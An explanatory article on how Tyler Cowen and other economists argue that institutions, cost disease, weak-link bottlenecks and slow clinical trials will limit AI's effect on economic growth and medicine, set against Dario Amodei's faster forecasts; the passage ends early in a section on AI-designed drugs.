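# Tyler Cowen and other economists on what limits AI's effect on medicine, science and growth

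## What did Cowen say in reply to "Machines of Loving Grace"?

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, and has a professional background in biology and neuroscience. Both expect AI to become extremely capable and to lengthen human lives, but they disagree about how long this will take. Amodei thinks AI could deliver most of a century's medical progress within a decade. Cowen thinks that people, organisations and laws will slow the change, so that it takes several decades, and that American economic growth will rise from its usual rate of about 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent.

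### Amodei's forecast

The exchange began in October 2024 with Amodei's long essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what the world might look like if powerful AI arrives and everything goes right. By "powerful AI" he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can do anything at a computer that a person working remotely can do, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. It can work on its own through tasks that take days or weeks, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can run laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies can run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He set that question aside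 and dated his predictions from when the system exists.

To estimate what such a system could get done, Amodei borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots add little, so the marginal returns to pilots are low. He proposed asking how much more gets done if you add intelligence and change nothing else, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

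Amodei listed five things that could limit what AI achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow no faster for a more intelligent scientist, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. The second is that data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is that some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people do now. The fourth is human constraints, which include legal requirements on clinical trials, habits people are unwilling to change, and the behaviour of governments. Amodei's examples of technologies held back in this way include nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth is the laws of physics.

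Amodei expected bottlenecks too, and he explicitly rejected the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days. He thought these limits would hold AI back heavily at first, but that it would gradually find ways around most of them. For instance, it might develop laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, or help improve the clinical trial system.

Amodei bases his estimate for medicine on a guess about the rate of major discoveries. He reckons that about one a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks talent limits the rate, because the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries and because many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could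 use it to edit genes. If powerful AI raised the rate at least tenfold, the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress would fit into 5 to 10, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into one, since experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others.

Cowen wrote that he had less confidence in AI's ability to raise economic growth than in its ability to invent things, because the economy involves so many human constraints.

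### Two sentences in reply

Cowen replied in a Marginal Revolution post, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, which consists of a link, one excerpt and two sentences of his own. The excerpt is the essay's paragraph about planes, pilots and the marginal returns to intelligence. Cowen says that human imperfections and the limits imposed by present institutions and laws are "more binding" than Amodei believes, and that he therefore expects slower progress. He also says that he agrees with much of the essay.

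That is the entire direct reply. Cowen gives no figure and does not name the laws or institutions he has in mind. He excerpted the part of the essay closest to his own discipline and did not dispute it. Economists say a constraint "binds" when it is what actually limits the result, so his objection concerns the size of one item on Amodei's list, the constraints from humans. He does not say in these two sentences whether he also doubts that AI could loosen those constraints over time, which matters at least as much for a forecast that covers a decade.

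Cowen made his full argument later, first in a long interview and then in a February 2025 post. It draws on cost disease (the tendency of slow-moving sectors to take up a growing share of spending), the way the weakest contributor can limit a whole team, and the slow spread of earlier technologies. He also gave a numerical estimate, which he had first published more than a year before Amodei's essay.

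### Half a percentage point

In an August 2023 newspaper column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*, Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and a half of a percentage point to annual American growth. He stressed the word "guess". He compared this with the Industrial Revolution, when British growth averaged only about 2.4 percent a year in its strongest period, from 1831 to 1873. That growth lifted a society out of near-subsistence and changed the world because it continued for decades.

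Cowen later gave only the upper end of his range. In an interview at a 2024 conference, published in January 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AI would not bring growth of 20 percent or more. Cowen said he expected AI to add "something like half a percentage point a year". On 3 February 2025, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) repeated the estimate and called it "very much a guess". He gave the same figure in a talk in New York, which New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) dates to 21 May 2026. Lichtenberg's *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (2026) reports that he told the audience growth would rise from 2 percent to 2.5 percent, because 40 to 50 percent of the economy, including government, health care and higher education, will be "very slow to adjust".

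Cowen has never published a model that yields the half point. He came closest to deriving it in a 2026 podcast interview, Sana's *Tyler Cowen*. He said that better software and inventory management raised American productivity growth by about half a percentage point between 1995 and 1998, which shows that a gain of that size is possible. He granted that AI is far better than the software of the 1990s. But he thinks growth is held back by people's ability to adopt and use AI, not by its quality, so he stays at half a point, "give or take". One episode of a few years is thin support for a forecast that covers decades, and Cowen doesn't claim it is stronger.

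This reasoning also explains why Cowen's estimate has hardly changed while the models have improved a great deal. If the pace depends on adoption, a smarter model is no reason to raise the estimate. He told his interviewer that he would revise it at once if he saw the most inefficient institutions rushing to build AI into their work, but he considers that highly unlikely.

An extra half point of growth makes little difference in a single year, but it compounds. An economy growing at 2.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent is about 16 percent larger after 30 years and 28 percent larger after 50. In the 2023 column, Cowen calculated that an income per head of $80,000 would grow in 50 years to almost $215,000 at the lower rate and almost $275,000 at the higher one. He gives particular weight to the effect on public debt. He said in New York that the faster rate would let American debt settle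 at a manageable level instead of exploding.

An economy that is 28 percent larger after 50 years is about 12 years ahead of where ordinary 2 percent growth would have put it. That gain is well worth having, but it is hard to reconcile with Cowen's statement to Patel that the extra half point will "transform the entire world" within 30 or 40 years. If he is right, much of the transformation must consist of things that growth figures measure poorly.

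Amodei has since become much bolder about growth than he was in his essay. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, report him as saying that AI could push annual growth to something like 10 to 15 percent.

### Optimism about the technology

Cowen ends the February 2025 post by writing that none of his views there rest on pessimism about what AI models can do. He says his opinion of the technology itself is roughly the average among the people he hears from, many of whom work on it. He told Patel that he trusts AI experts on how good AI will become, and scholars who study the spread of new technologies on how fast it will be adopted. He thinks most economists are "out to lunch" on the first question and AI experts are "basically totally wrong" on the second. He therefore expects AI to be amazing in the long run and a "tough slog" in the short run.

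Cowen has kept to this position since. In September 2026, when a group of leading mathematicians protested against the AI companies' treatment of their field, he admitted in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (Cowen, 2026) that he found it disturbing to imagine economists who simply press a button for the right answer. He still expected the benefits to economic science to be "enormous".

### Cures, and how soon

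Cowen (2026) returned to Amodei's medical forecast in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk he gave on 8 July 2026 at the AI company Google DeepMind in London. He flatly rejected the idea, which he attributed to Amodei, that "in a few years, we're going to cure everything". He added that people in the biosciences do not believe it either, even those who are enthusiastic about AI, but he named none of them. His stronger reason was that AI will produce a flood of ideas that somebody has to test. Even where an AI can simulate a drug's effect and people more or less trust the simulation, he expects regulators to keep demanding human trials. In the same passage he said that people "will live a lot longer".

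"Cure everything" overstates what Amodei wrote. He predicts reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He expects better treatments for heart disease, diabetes and most other ailments, and says some rare cancers may persist. The "few years" are the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that in September 2026, after Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes, Amodei again predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years.

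Cancer shows most clearly how far apart Amodei and Cowen are, because they expect similar progress without AI. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and infers that human science alone would eliminate most cancer within this century. In his 2023 column, Cowen estimated that cures for most cancers would take 70 or 80 years without the boost from AI but could take 30 with it, which points to the early 2050s. Amodei's essay points to some time between 2031 and 2036, on an aggressive timeline for the AI itself.

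Cowen's other remarks imply a similar rate. He suggested to Patel that a drug that would have taken 20 years might take 10, and in the Sana interview he said that over something like 40 years "we'll basically cure everything that kills people". Taken together, his estimates have medicine moving perhaps two or three times as fast as it otherwise would, compared with ten times in Amodei's. Cowen's figures are offhand, and Amodei says he used no rigorous method for his own list of cures. Cowen is the more cautious of the two, but even doubling the pace of medicine would be extraordinary by any historical standard.

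In the Sana interview, he also explains how such progress could barely show up in the growth figures. Before a cure for pancreatic cancer exists, its price is in effect infinite, because no amount of money will buy one. Once the cure exists, it has an ordinary price, and statisticians have no good way to convert that drop into a growth rate. Cowen adds that what we now call health care, which he regards as the most bottlenecked part of the economy, could grow to 30 or 40 percent of it. People could then live far longer while measured growth stayed unremarkable.

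## Why would far more intelligence raise growth only a little?

Production needs many different inputs, and plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of the others. Cowen argues this using cost disease, the O-ring model (a theory of teamwork), and a general rule about scarce inputs that covers both. This reasoning limits how much AI can add to output as long as there is necessary work it cannot do. It does not establish how quickly the economy approaches that limit, and Cowen's half-point estimate depends heavily on the speed.

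### The slow half of the economy

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described cost disease in the 1960s, with a string quartet as their standard example. Four musicians need as long to play a piece today as they did two centuries ago. Factory workers meanwhile produce more each year and earn more, so concert halls have to raise musicians' pay too, or the musicians will find other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep buying them, the sector with slow productivity growth takes a growing share of all spending. Overall growth is an average of each sector's growth, weighted by spending, so the slow sector pulls it down more and more.

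Cowen thinks much of the American economy resembles the quartet. He told Patel that government consumption makes up 18 percent of the economy, health care almost 20 and education 6 or 7. He had no figure for nonprofits but thought they would bring the total to about half. He called these numbers guesses, and the true share is probably somewhat below half because the categories overlap. Public schools belong to both government and education, and many hospitals are nonprofits. He expects organisations in these sectors that fail to use AI to survive for perhaps 30 years before others replace them.

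Most of these sectors are slow for a different reason from the quartet, which cannot play faster without spoiling the music. A university could reorganise its teaching around AI if its staff agreed to. Cowen's evidence is about how hard it is to get that agreement. In the February 2025 post, he writes that he would convince a sceptic by having them sit in on a faculty senate meeting. The difficulty of getting agreement is a reason to expect delay, but it doesn't show that these sectors will stay slow for good.

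### The worst performer on the team

The O-ring model is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the version that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, making a product requires many tasks, and the quality of each task multiplies the quality of all the others. If nine tasks are done perfectly and one is done at half quality, output is half what it would be if all ten were done perfectly.

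Cowen uses a stricter version, in which the worst performer sets the level for the whole team. His example is basketball, where opponents can keep shooting over the weakest defender however good the other four are. He expects humans will soon be the weakest members of teams that include AI. A better model will then help the humans only a little, and most of its extra intelligence will be wasted. He makes an exception for specialised calculations that a machine can do without people. That exception could become large, because an AI that handles a whole project doesn't have to wait for human teammates.

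Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a human researcher still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Nobody is 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, even though a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use then.

The rule behind Amodei's example of planes and pilots also applies beyond musicians and teams. When intelligence becomes abundant, the inputs that are still scarce limit growth. Cowen pointed out to Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the knowledge needed to supply it is not scarce. In rich countries, he expects the scarce inputs to include energy, permission from regulators and the willingness of staff to work with AI.

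### Intelligence and wages

Cowen argues that adding IQ to the economy should not raise productivity dramatically, because people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. He told Patel that very successful people combine eight or nine strengths with great determination, and that the combination, more than any single strength, is rare. He gave no figures and cited no study.

Even if the wage data are as he describes, they are weak evidence about machines. A wage measures what one somewhat smarter person can earn in an economy that otherwise stays the same. It excludes most of the value of a discovery, which usually goes to people other than the discoverer. The data also cover only the human range of ability, and a person with a higher IQ still has one body and the same hours in a day, while an AI system can run as a million copies. Patel himself replied that AI would supply the rest of the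 combination too, because it will be conscientious and work around the clock. Cowen accepted that it would be smart and conscientious but did not change his estimate.

Cowen answers the objection about superhuman ability with Kremer's O-ring model, but the model and the wage data do not support each other as neatly as he suggests. The model implies that wages should rise steeply with skill, because skilled workers team up with each other and a single mistake is so costly. If wages barely rise with IQ, either IQ is not the skill that matters or the model describes few workplaces. Cowen's co-blogger Alex Tabarrok takes nearly the opposite view and has argued that the American economy is badly short of extremely intelligent workers.

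### A worked example

An economy with only two goods, houses and computer code, shows how strong the ceiling is. The setup follows Coey (2025), a blog post. Suppose 50 workers build houses and 50 write code. Each produces one unit a year, and people want exactly one unit of code with every house. Then AI makes coders ten times as productive. If everyone stays in the same job, there are 500 units of code but still only 50 houses, so nobody is better off. If workers can move, about 9 of them write 91 units of code and the other 91 build 91 houses. Output rises from 50 pairs to 91, which is 1.82 times as much.

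| Productivity of coders | Total output | Workers building houses |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 67% |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 91% |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 99% |
| Infinite | 2.00 | 100% |

Almost all the benefit comes early. Raising the gain in coding productivity from tenfold to infinite adds only a tenth to output, because by then hardly anyone is left to move out of coding.

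Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, since people can usually replace some of one good with another. Economists measure how easily they do so with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero in the example. For any σ below one, if a group of tasks with an initial share s of spending becomes infinitely productive and the workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

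(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

To see why, suppose today's mix of goods costs 1. In the standard production function of this kind, that cost raised to the power 1 − σ is the sum of one term for each group of tasks. Today the terms equal the groups' shares of spending, which are s for the automated tasks and 1 − s for the rest. Making the automated tasks free removes s from the sum, so the cost falls to (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)) and output per worker is multiplied by the inverse of that cost.

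When s is one half, the factor is 2 if σ is 0, 4 if σ is 0.5 and 16 if σ is 0.75. It grows without limit as σ approaches 1. Moderately different estimates of σ therefore lead to very different estimates of what AI could eventually do.

None of these ceilings alone implies a gain as small as half a percentage point a year. Even with fixed proportions, a tenfold productivity gain in half the economy, spread over 30 years, would add about two points to annual growth. For the gain to be only half a point, productivity in that half would have to end up only about 38 percent higher than it would have been without AI. So Cowen must also believe that change will be fairly slow in the sectors that do adopt AI, or that those sectors make up much less than half the economy.

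### Jones and Tonetti's model

The fullest attempt to quantify weak links is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles (Chad) Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They model the economy as a fixed set of tasks, all of them necessary. A person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Automating a task means switching from a person to a machine. Firms switch when the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep improving at the task and people hardly do.

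Jones and Tonetti first apply this to the American private business sector since 1950, where they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (the growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain) would not have happened. The weak links soon limit the gains from better machines on the same tasks.

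For this, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks were automated and when, but no such record exists. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed essential tasks for each sector and estimated how far each was automated, decade by decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of private business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their result depends heavily on it. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

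They set σ at 0.3. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model those are upper bounds on σ. They also note that computers' share of national income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. This fall would be expected if σ is below one, because the price of an increasingly abundant input then falls faster than its use grows.

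Their simulations add a feedback loop in which automation and research speed each other up. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Infinite income means only that the equations no longer apply, but growth would be extraordinary well before then.

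Cowen's guess falls between the two. He expects growth of about 2.5 percent within the next few decades, which the slow simulation reaches only in 2075. The slow simulation is also close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, and growth eventually explodes if that number is above one. It is 0.95 for private business, but their approximate formula gives about 1.3 when σ is 0.5 instead of 0.3.

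The results have changed between drafts, and Jones and Tonetti label them preliminary. The abstract that Marginal Revolution posted in February 2026 put the gain in 2060 at 19 percent instead of 13. In Jones's 1 May slides for a talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040. A later version seems to have lowered σ to 0.2, the value Peter McCluskey quoted in July on the blog Bayesian Investor. Across these versions, growth in the fast case has increased, but growth in the slow case has remained low.

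Jones's best-known illustration assumes that displaced workers contribute nothing to other tasks. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the published version of Jones's essay calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, taken as half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19 percent. The formula leaves the inputs to all other tasks unchanged. If the displaced workers could move into those tasks and do them as well as the people already there, output would more than double. Not all accountants will become good electricians, so the actual gain lies between these two results. The full simulations do let workers move to other tasks.

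Cowen cannot easily claim this research as support, because he wrote in the February 2025 post that the standard growth models and "their offshoots" will not give reliable answers about AI, and Jones and Tonetti's model is one of those offshoots. He also rejected an earlier model of Jones's, in which the number of people drives the supply of ideas, as "far too much a one-factor model". When Patel asked what doubling the world's population would do, Cowen was not sure that growth would noticeably change. But he thought that an economy with a tenth of today's people could not have reached its present size, because shrinking does more harm than growing does good. He did not explain why, beyond remarking that companies that shrink too much often collapse.

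### Could AI do the scarce work too?

Patel raised the most direct objection to cost disease. Barbers' wages rise because labour is scarce and other industries compete for it, but AI could add workers to barbershops and restaurants as readily as to Google. Cowen answered that cost disease is only one instance of the general rule, and that other inputs would become scarce instead. But if machines can do the work in the slow sectors, Baumol's mechanism no longer holds growth back, and the argument has to rest on limits such as energy, land, regulation and public opposition. Those may well be enough, but we can no longer use the share of the economy that is government, health care and education to judge how tightly growth is limited.

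Some of Cowen's critics argue that half a point makes sense only if AI soon stops improving. Cowen assumes it will keep improving, and the worked example shows how his estimate could still hold, because further progress in coding hardly matters once coders are ten times as productive. But AI can also improve by learning to do new tasks, which raises s. With σ at 0.5, automating half the economy raises output at most fourfold, while automating 90 percent of it could raise output a hundredfold. Better AI would therefore matter a great deal if the remaining bottlenecks were tasks it could learn, but much less if they were laws, or services that people want only from other people.

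McCluskey disagrees with Jones and Tonetti about how fast s will rise. In their historical data, machines take over roughly 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and at that rate automating half of those tasks would take about 35 years. McCluskey argues on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that AI systems that learn many kinds of task have broken this trend, too recently to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. He expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He expects some weak links to remain, such as energy, but few that involve human labour.

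The point about the data is sound, since a trend measured before 2023 cannot rule out a later break. The date for the robots is much less certain, because McCluskey extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones. A discouraging precedent in Jones's slides is self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since they succeeded in a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

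Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model's structure. In an early version, new ideas improve machines equally at every task, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks, where returns are highest. The model also doesn't separately account for AI that improves AI. Both omissions lead to slower growth in the model. The first seems more serious, because the weak-link theory itself implies that the scarcest task pays best. Coey acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. Davidson and colleagues have built one and find, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

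### Slow growth and rising living standards

In the earlier post, Coey accepts that cost disease may hold growth down but denies that this would make AI unimportant. As code becomes almost free, the share of income people spend on it falls toward zero, so even a huge increase in code output adds almost nothing to overall growth. Growth could fall to zero in a society that had become, as Coey puts it, "massively richer".

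In the worked example, growth does fall to zero, but only after output has doubled, and living standards rise by the same amount. Coey notes that growth figures added up over time track living standards as long as people divide their spending the same way at every level of income and statisticians measure quality correctly. Living standards can rise far more than measured growth only if one of those conditions fails.

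The second often fails, especially for goods that did not exist before. Artificial light became vastly better and cheaper over two centuries, and the economist William Nordhaus showed that official statistics had missed most of the gain. Innovation can also create substitutes where none seemed possible. Most people now hear string quartets on recordings, which in the formula means a higher σ and a higher ceiling. Medicine may be the most important case, for the reason Cowen gave with his example of pancreatic cancer.

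## Would clinical trials still set the pace if AI found drugs faster?

Clinical trials would probably still set the pace for most diseases, unless the trials themselves became shorter. In his February 2025 post, Cowen considered what would happen if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs. He wrote that until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "gets its act together", the constraint will be the rate of approval, not the rate of discovery. But he also guessed that a drug that would have taken 20 years might take 10, which is a large improvement for a process with a bottleneck. Whether both claims can be right depends on how much of the 20 years is spent finding the drug and how much is spent testing it.

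### Where the years go

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. If the results are good, the company asks the FDA for permission to test the molecule in people.

Human testing has three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the FDA's typical figures for each. Phase I takes several months and tests the drug's safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase II takes up to two years and tests for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase III takes one to four years and compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients. The company then submits its results, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug.

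Developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to a journal estimate that Bilodeau (2026) cites in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* Suppose a drug spends 4 years in discovery and animal testing, 7.5 years in human trials (including the gaps between phases) and 1 year under review.

| Illustrative case | Before trials | Trials | Review | Total years |
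|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 7.5 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 | 7.5 | 1 | 8.9 |
| Total time halved | 0.4 | 4.85 | 1 | 6.25 |
| One-year trials as well | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |

Tenfold faster discovery cuts the total time by 29 percent, and instant discovery would save only another five months. To halve the total, as Cowen expects, trials would also have to get about a third shorter. So unless discovery takes up most of the 20 years for the drugs he has in mind, he is already assuming that trials will speed up considerably.

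The gap between 8.9 and 2.4 years matters even more in Amodei's compressed 21st century, in which medicine has only 5 to 10 years. He expects many problems to need "a few tries". If each attempt has to wait for the result of the last, ten years allow one attempt at the slower pace and four at the faster one. Companies can run many projects at once, but that takes more patients, clinics and money, and doesn't shorten the wait for any of them.

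### Amodei's case for faster trials

Amodei accepts in his essay that bureaucracy slows trials, but he thinks much of the delay occurs because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, and he sees a similar pattern in Alzheimer's drugs. Only a huge trial can distinguish such a small benefit from chance, and regulators then have to decide whether the benefit is worth the harm.

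Drugs that work very well get through clinical trials faster. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which took nine months, and he argues two months should have been enough. He suggests a drug might take about a year from start to finish. He also hopes AI will produce better animal and cell models, or even simulations, so that fewer drugs fail in people and researchers need fewer rounds of trials. He considers this especially important for drugs against ageing, a process that takes decades.

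He is right about the statistics. As a rough rule, the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so tripling the effect cuts the number to about a ninth. But the vaccines are an unusually favourable example, because COVID was so common in 2020 that the trials recorded enough infections within months. The nine months also ended in an emergency authorisation, and the first full American approval came in August 2021.

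In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei agreed, and said trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then said "suppose it takes a year", which critics have since mistakenly attributed to Amodei. The mistake matters little, because Amodei's essay contains almost the same figure.

Later in the interview, Amodei came close to Cowen's view. He said AI would speed up discovery so much that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up", and he called for reform of a system that regulators designed for drugs that barely work. But he was not very worried about rich countries. He said regulators find it hard to stop a product that is clearly the best available and can make a lot of money. Cowen is much less confident that institutions will give way.

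### A high chance of success does not make a trial fast

Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, replied to the interview in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites takes time however good the drug is. It also takes time for patients to metabolise the drug and for any side effects to appear.

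Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs on rats whose ovaries they have removed. The rats lose bone much as women do, and their response to a drug predicts the human response well. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7 percent of phase III trials, compared with an average of 57.8 percent across all diseases.

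Trials of drugs to prevent fractures are slow even though they are among the most likely to succeed. They typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Fractures are uncommon even among people at high risk, so a trial has to run until enough of them occur. Only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development, which Teslo attributes to the cost of proving a benefit. Cheap older drugs that already prevent fractures probably discourage investors too, because a new drug has to improve on them.

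This example shows that reliable drugs can still need slow trials. It does not fully answer Amodei, because his argument is about how well a drug works rather than how likely it is to work at all. Much better drugs would shorten some trials. Suppose 2 percent of patients would normally have a fracture each year, and a trial gives the new drug to half of its 10,000 participants. If the drug prevents a quarter of fractures, the trial needs about 510 fractures for a 90 percent chance of detecting the benefit, which takes about three years. If the drug prevents half of them, the trial needs only about 90 fractures, which occur within seven months.

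But a trial also has to look for harm, and a large benefit does not make harm quicker to find. If a side effect affects one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people must take the drug for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If a harm takes five years to develop, researchers can't observe it any sooner. Teslo acknowledges that researchers can stop a trial early when a drug works overwhelmingly well, but she doesn't think this solves the general problem. Ageing is the extreme case, because proving that a drug lengthens healthy life would mean following many people for decades.

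### More approvals from the same trials

Better drugs would help even if no trial ran any faster. According to Teslo, about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials eventually succeed. The FDA's pass rates for the three phases multiply to only 6 or 7 percent, mainly because its phase III rate is much lower than hers. At Teslo's rate, 100 drugs entering trials produce 10 approvals. If AI raised the success rate to 30 percent, they would produce 30.

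Cowen's example leaves out the possibility that AI also improves the quality of drug ideas. If AI supplied ten times as many ideas of today's quality, companies could not afford to test most of them. But if the ideas were also better, more trials would succeed and approvals would rise without any change at the FDA. Approvals could rise at most tenfold this way, if every trial succeeded.

Abhishaike Mahajan, who works at the cancer start-up Noetik, agrees with Cowen that testing drugs is the bottleneck. He says in *AI After Drug Development* that drug developers rarely lack interesting ideas, but that testing them is enormously expensive. He would therefore use AI to improve the trials. About 95 percent of cancer drugs fail, and he would count a reduction to 70 percent as success. Companies would then need three or four attempts on average for each approved drug, instead of 20, and could afford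 to test many more drugs.

Noetik tries to predict which patients will respond to a drug. A trial that enrols only those patients should show a larger effect, so it can enrol fewer people. Unlearn.AI uses data from past Alzheimer's trials to simulate a comparison group, so that a new trial needn't recruit a full one. Artera AI has FDA approval for a test that predicts which prostate cancer patients will benefit from a hormone-blocking treatment. It developed the test using samples from other companies' phase III trials. Mahajan has a stake in this approach, but he admits it is not obvious that any of this work has produced benefits yet.

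Teslo doubts that AI can push success rates close to 100 percent while trials remain slow. Developers train most of their AI systems on data from cells and animals, which are often a poor guide to people. Better predictions require more human data, particularly from small early trials, where researchers learn how a drug and a disease behave. AI could therefore improve only as fast as those trials produce results.

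### Which delays could reform remove?

Biology determines some of the delay in trials, such as the wait for a bone to break or a tumour to return. Governments could reduce other delays by removing duplicate reviews and clarifying requirements. Much of the remaining delay comes from organisational work, such as recruiting patients and shipping temperature-sensitive vials between hospitals. Teslo expects AI to help with paperwork, choosing trial sites and finding suitable patients, but she thinks the savings will be small without deep regulatory reform.

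Surrogate endpoints can sometimes shorten even the biological wait. These are measurements that regulators accept in place of the outcome that matters to patients. In osteoporosis, for example, bone density could stand in for fractures. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which suggests that surrogates also affect which drugs companies develop. The FDA relied on them in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment in it by 7 to 23 percent, partly because more of the patent's life remains. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways too, so trial length may not explain the whole gap in investment.

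A drug can improve a surrogate measure without helping patients. In 1990, Lawrence Riggs and colleagues reported that fluoride greatly increased bone density in the spine but did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and that patients who took it had more fractures elsewhere. Regulators therefore need evidence that a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients, and gathering that evidence itself takes large trials.

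The effort to win the FDA's acceptance of bone density as a surrogate measure lasted 12 years. Teslo traced the delay to scattered trial data and a long, opaque FDA procedure rather than to the science. Many companies held the data, and none had much reason to pay for a measure that all its competitors could use. AI might identify promising surrogates, but it cannot make companies share their data. This case supports Cowen's emphasis on institutions better than his own example does.

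Teslo also proposes copying Australia's Clinical Trial Notification system. In the United States, both an ethics board and the FDA review a drug before its first trial in people. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials, and the researchers only have to notify the regulator, which can still inspect a trial or stop it. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast. She would use this system for most first trials of conventional drugs and keep a stricter process for riskier treatments such as new gene therapies.

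If this saved six months, the 8.9 years in the worked example would fall only to 8.4. The greater benefit would come from running more early trials and learning from them sooner. Phase III trials, which take the most time and money, would be no shorter.

Replacing human trials with simulations would be a far more radical change. In his July 2026 talk, Cowen expected people to insist on human tests anyway. He also expected running experiments to become a major source of jobs, with many people working as subjects. More workers and subjects would ease the constraint in his 2025 example by allowing more drugs to go through trials at once, but researchers would still have to wait for each drug's results.

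### Results for AI-designed drugs

As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. One of the most advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease scars the lungs, and patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule.

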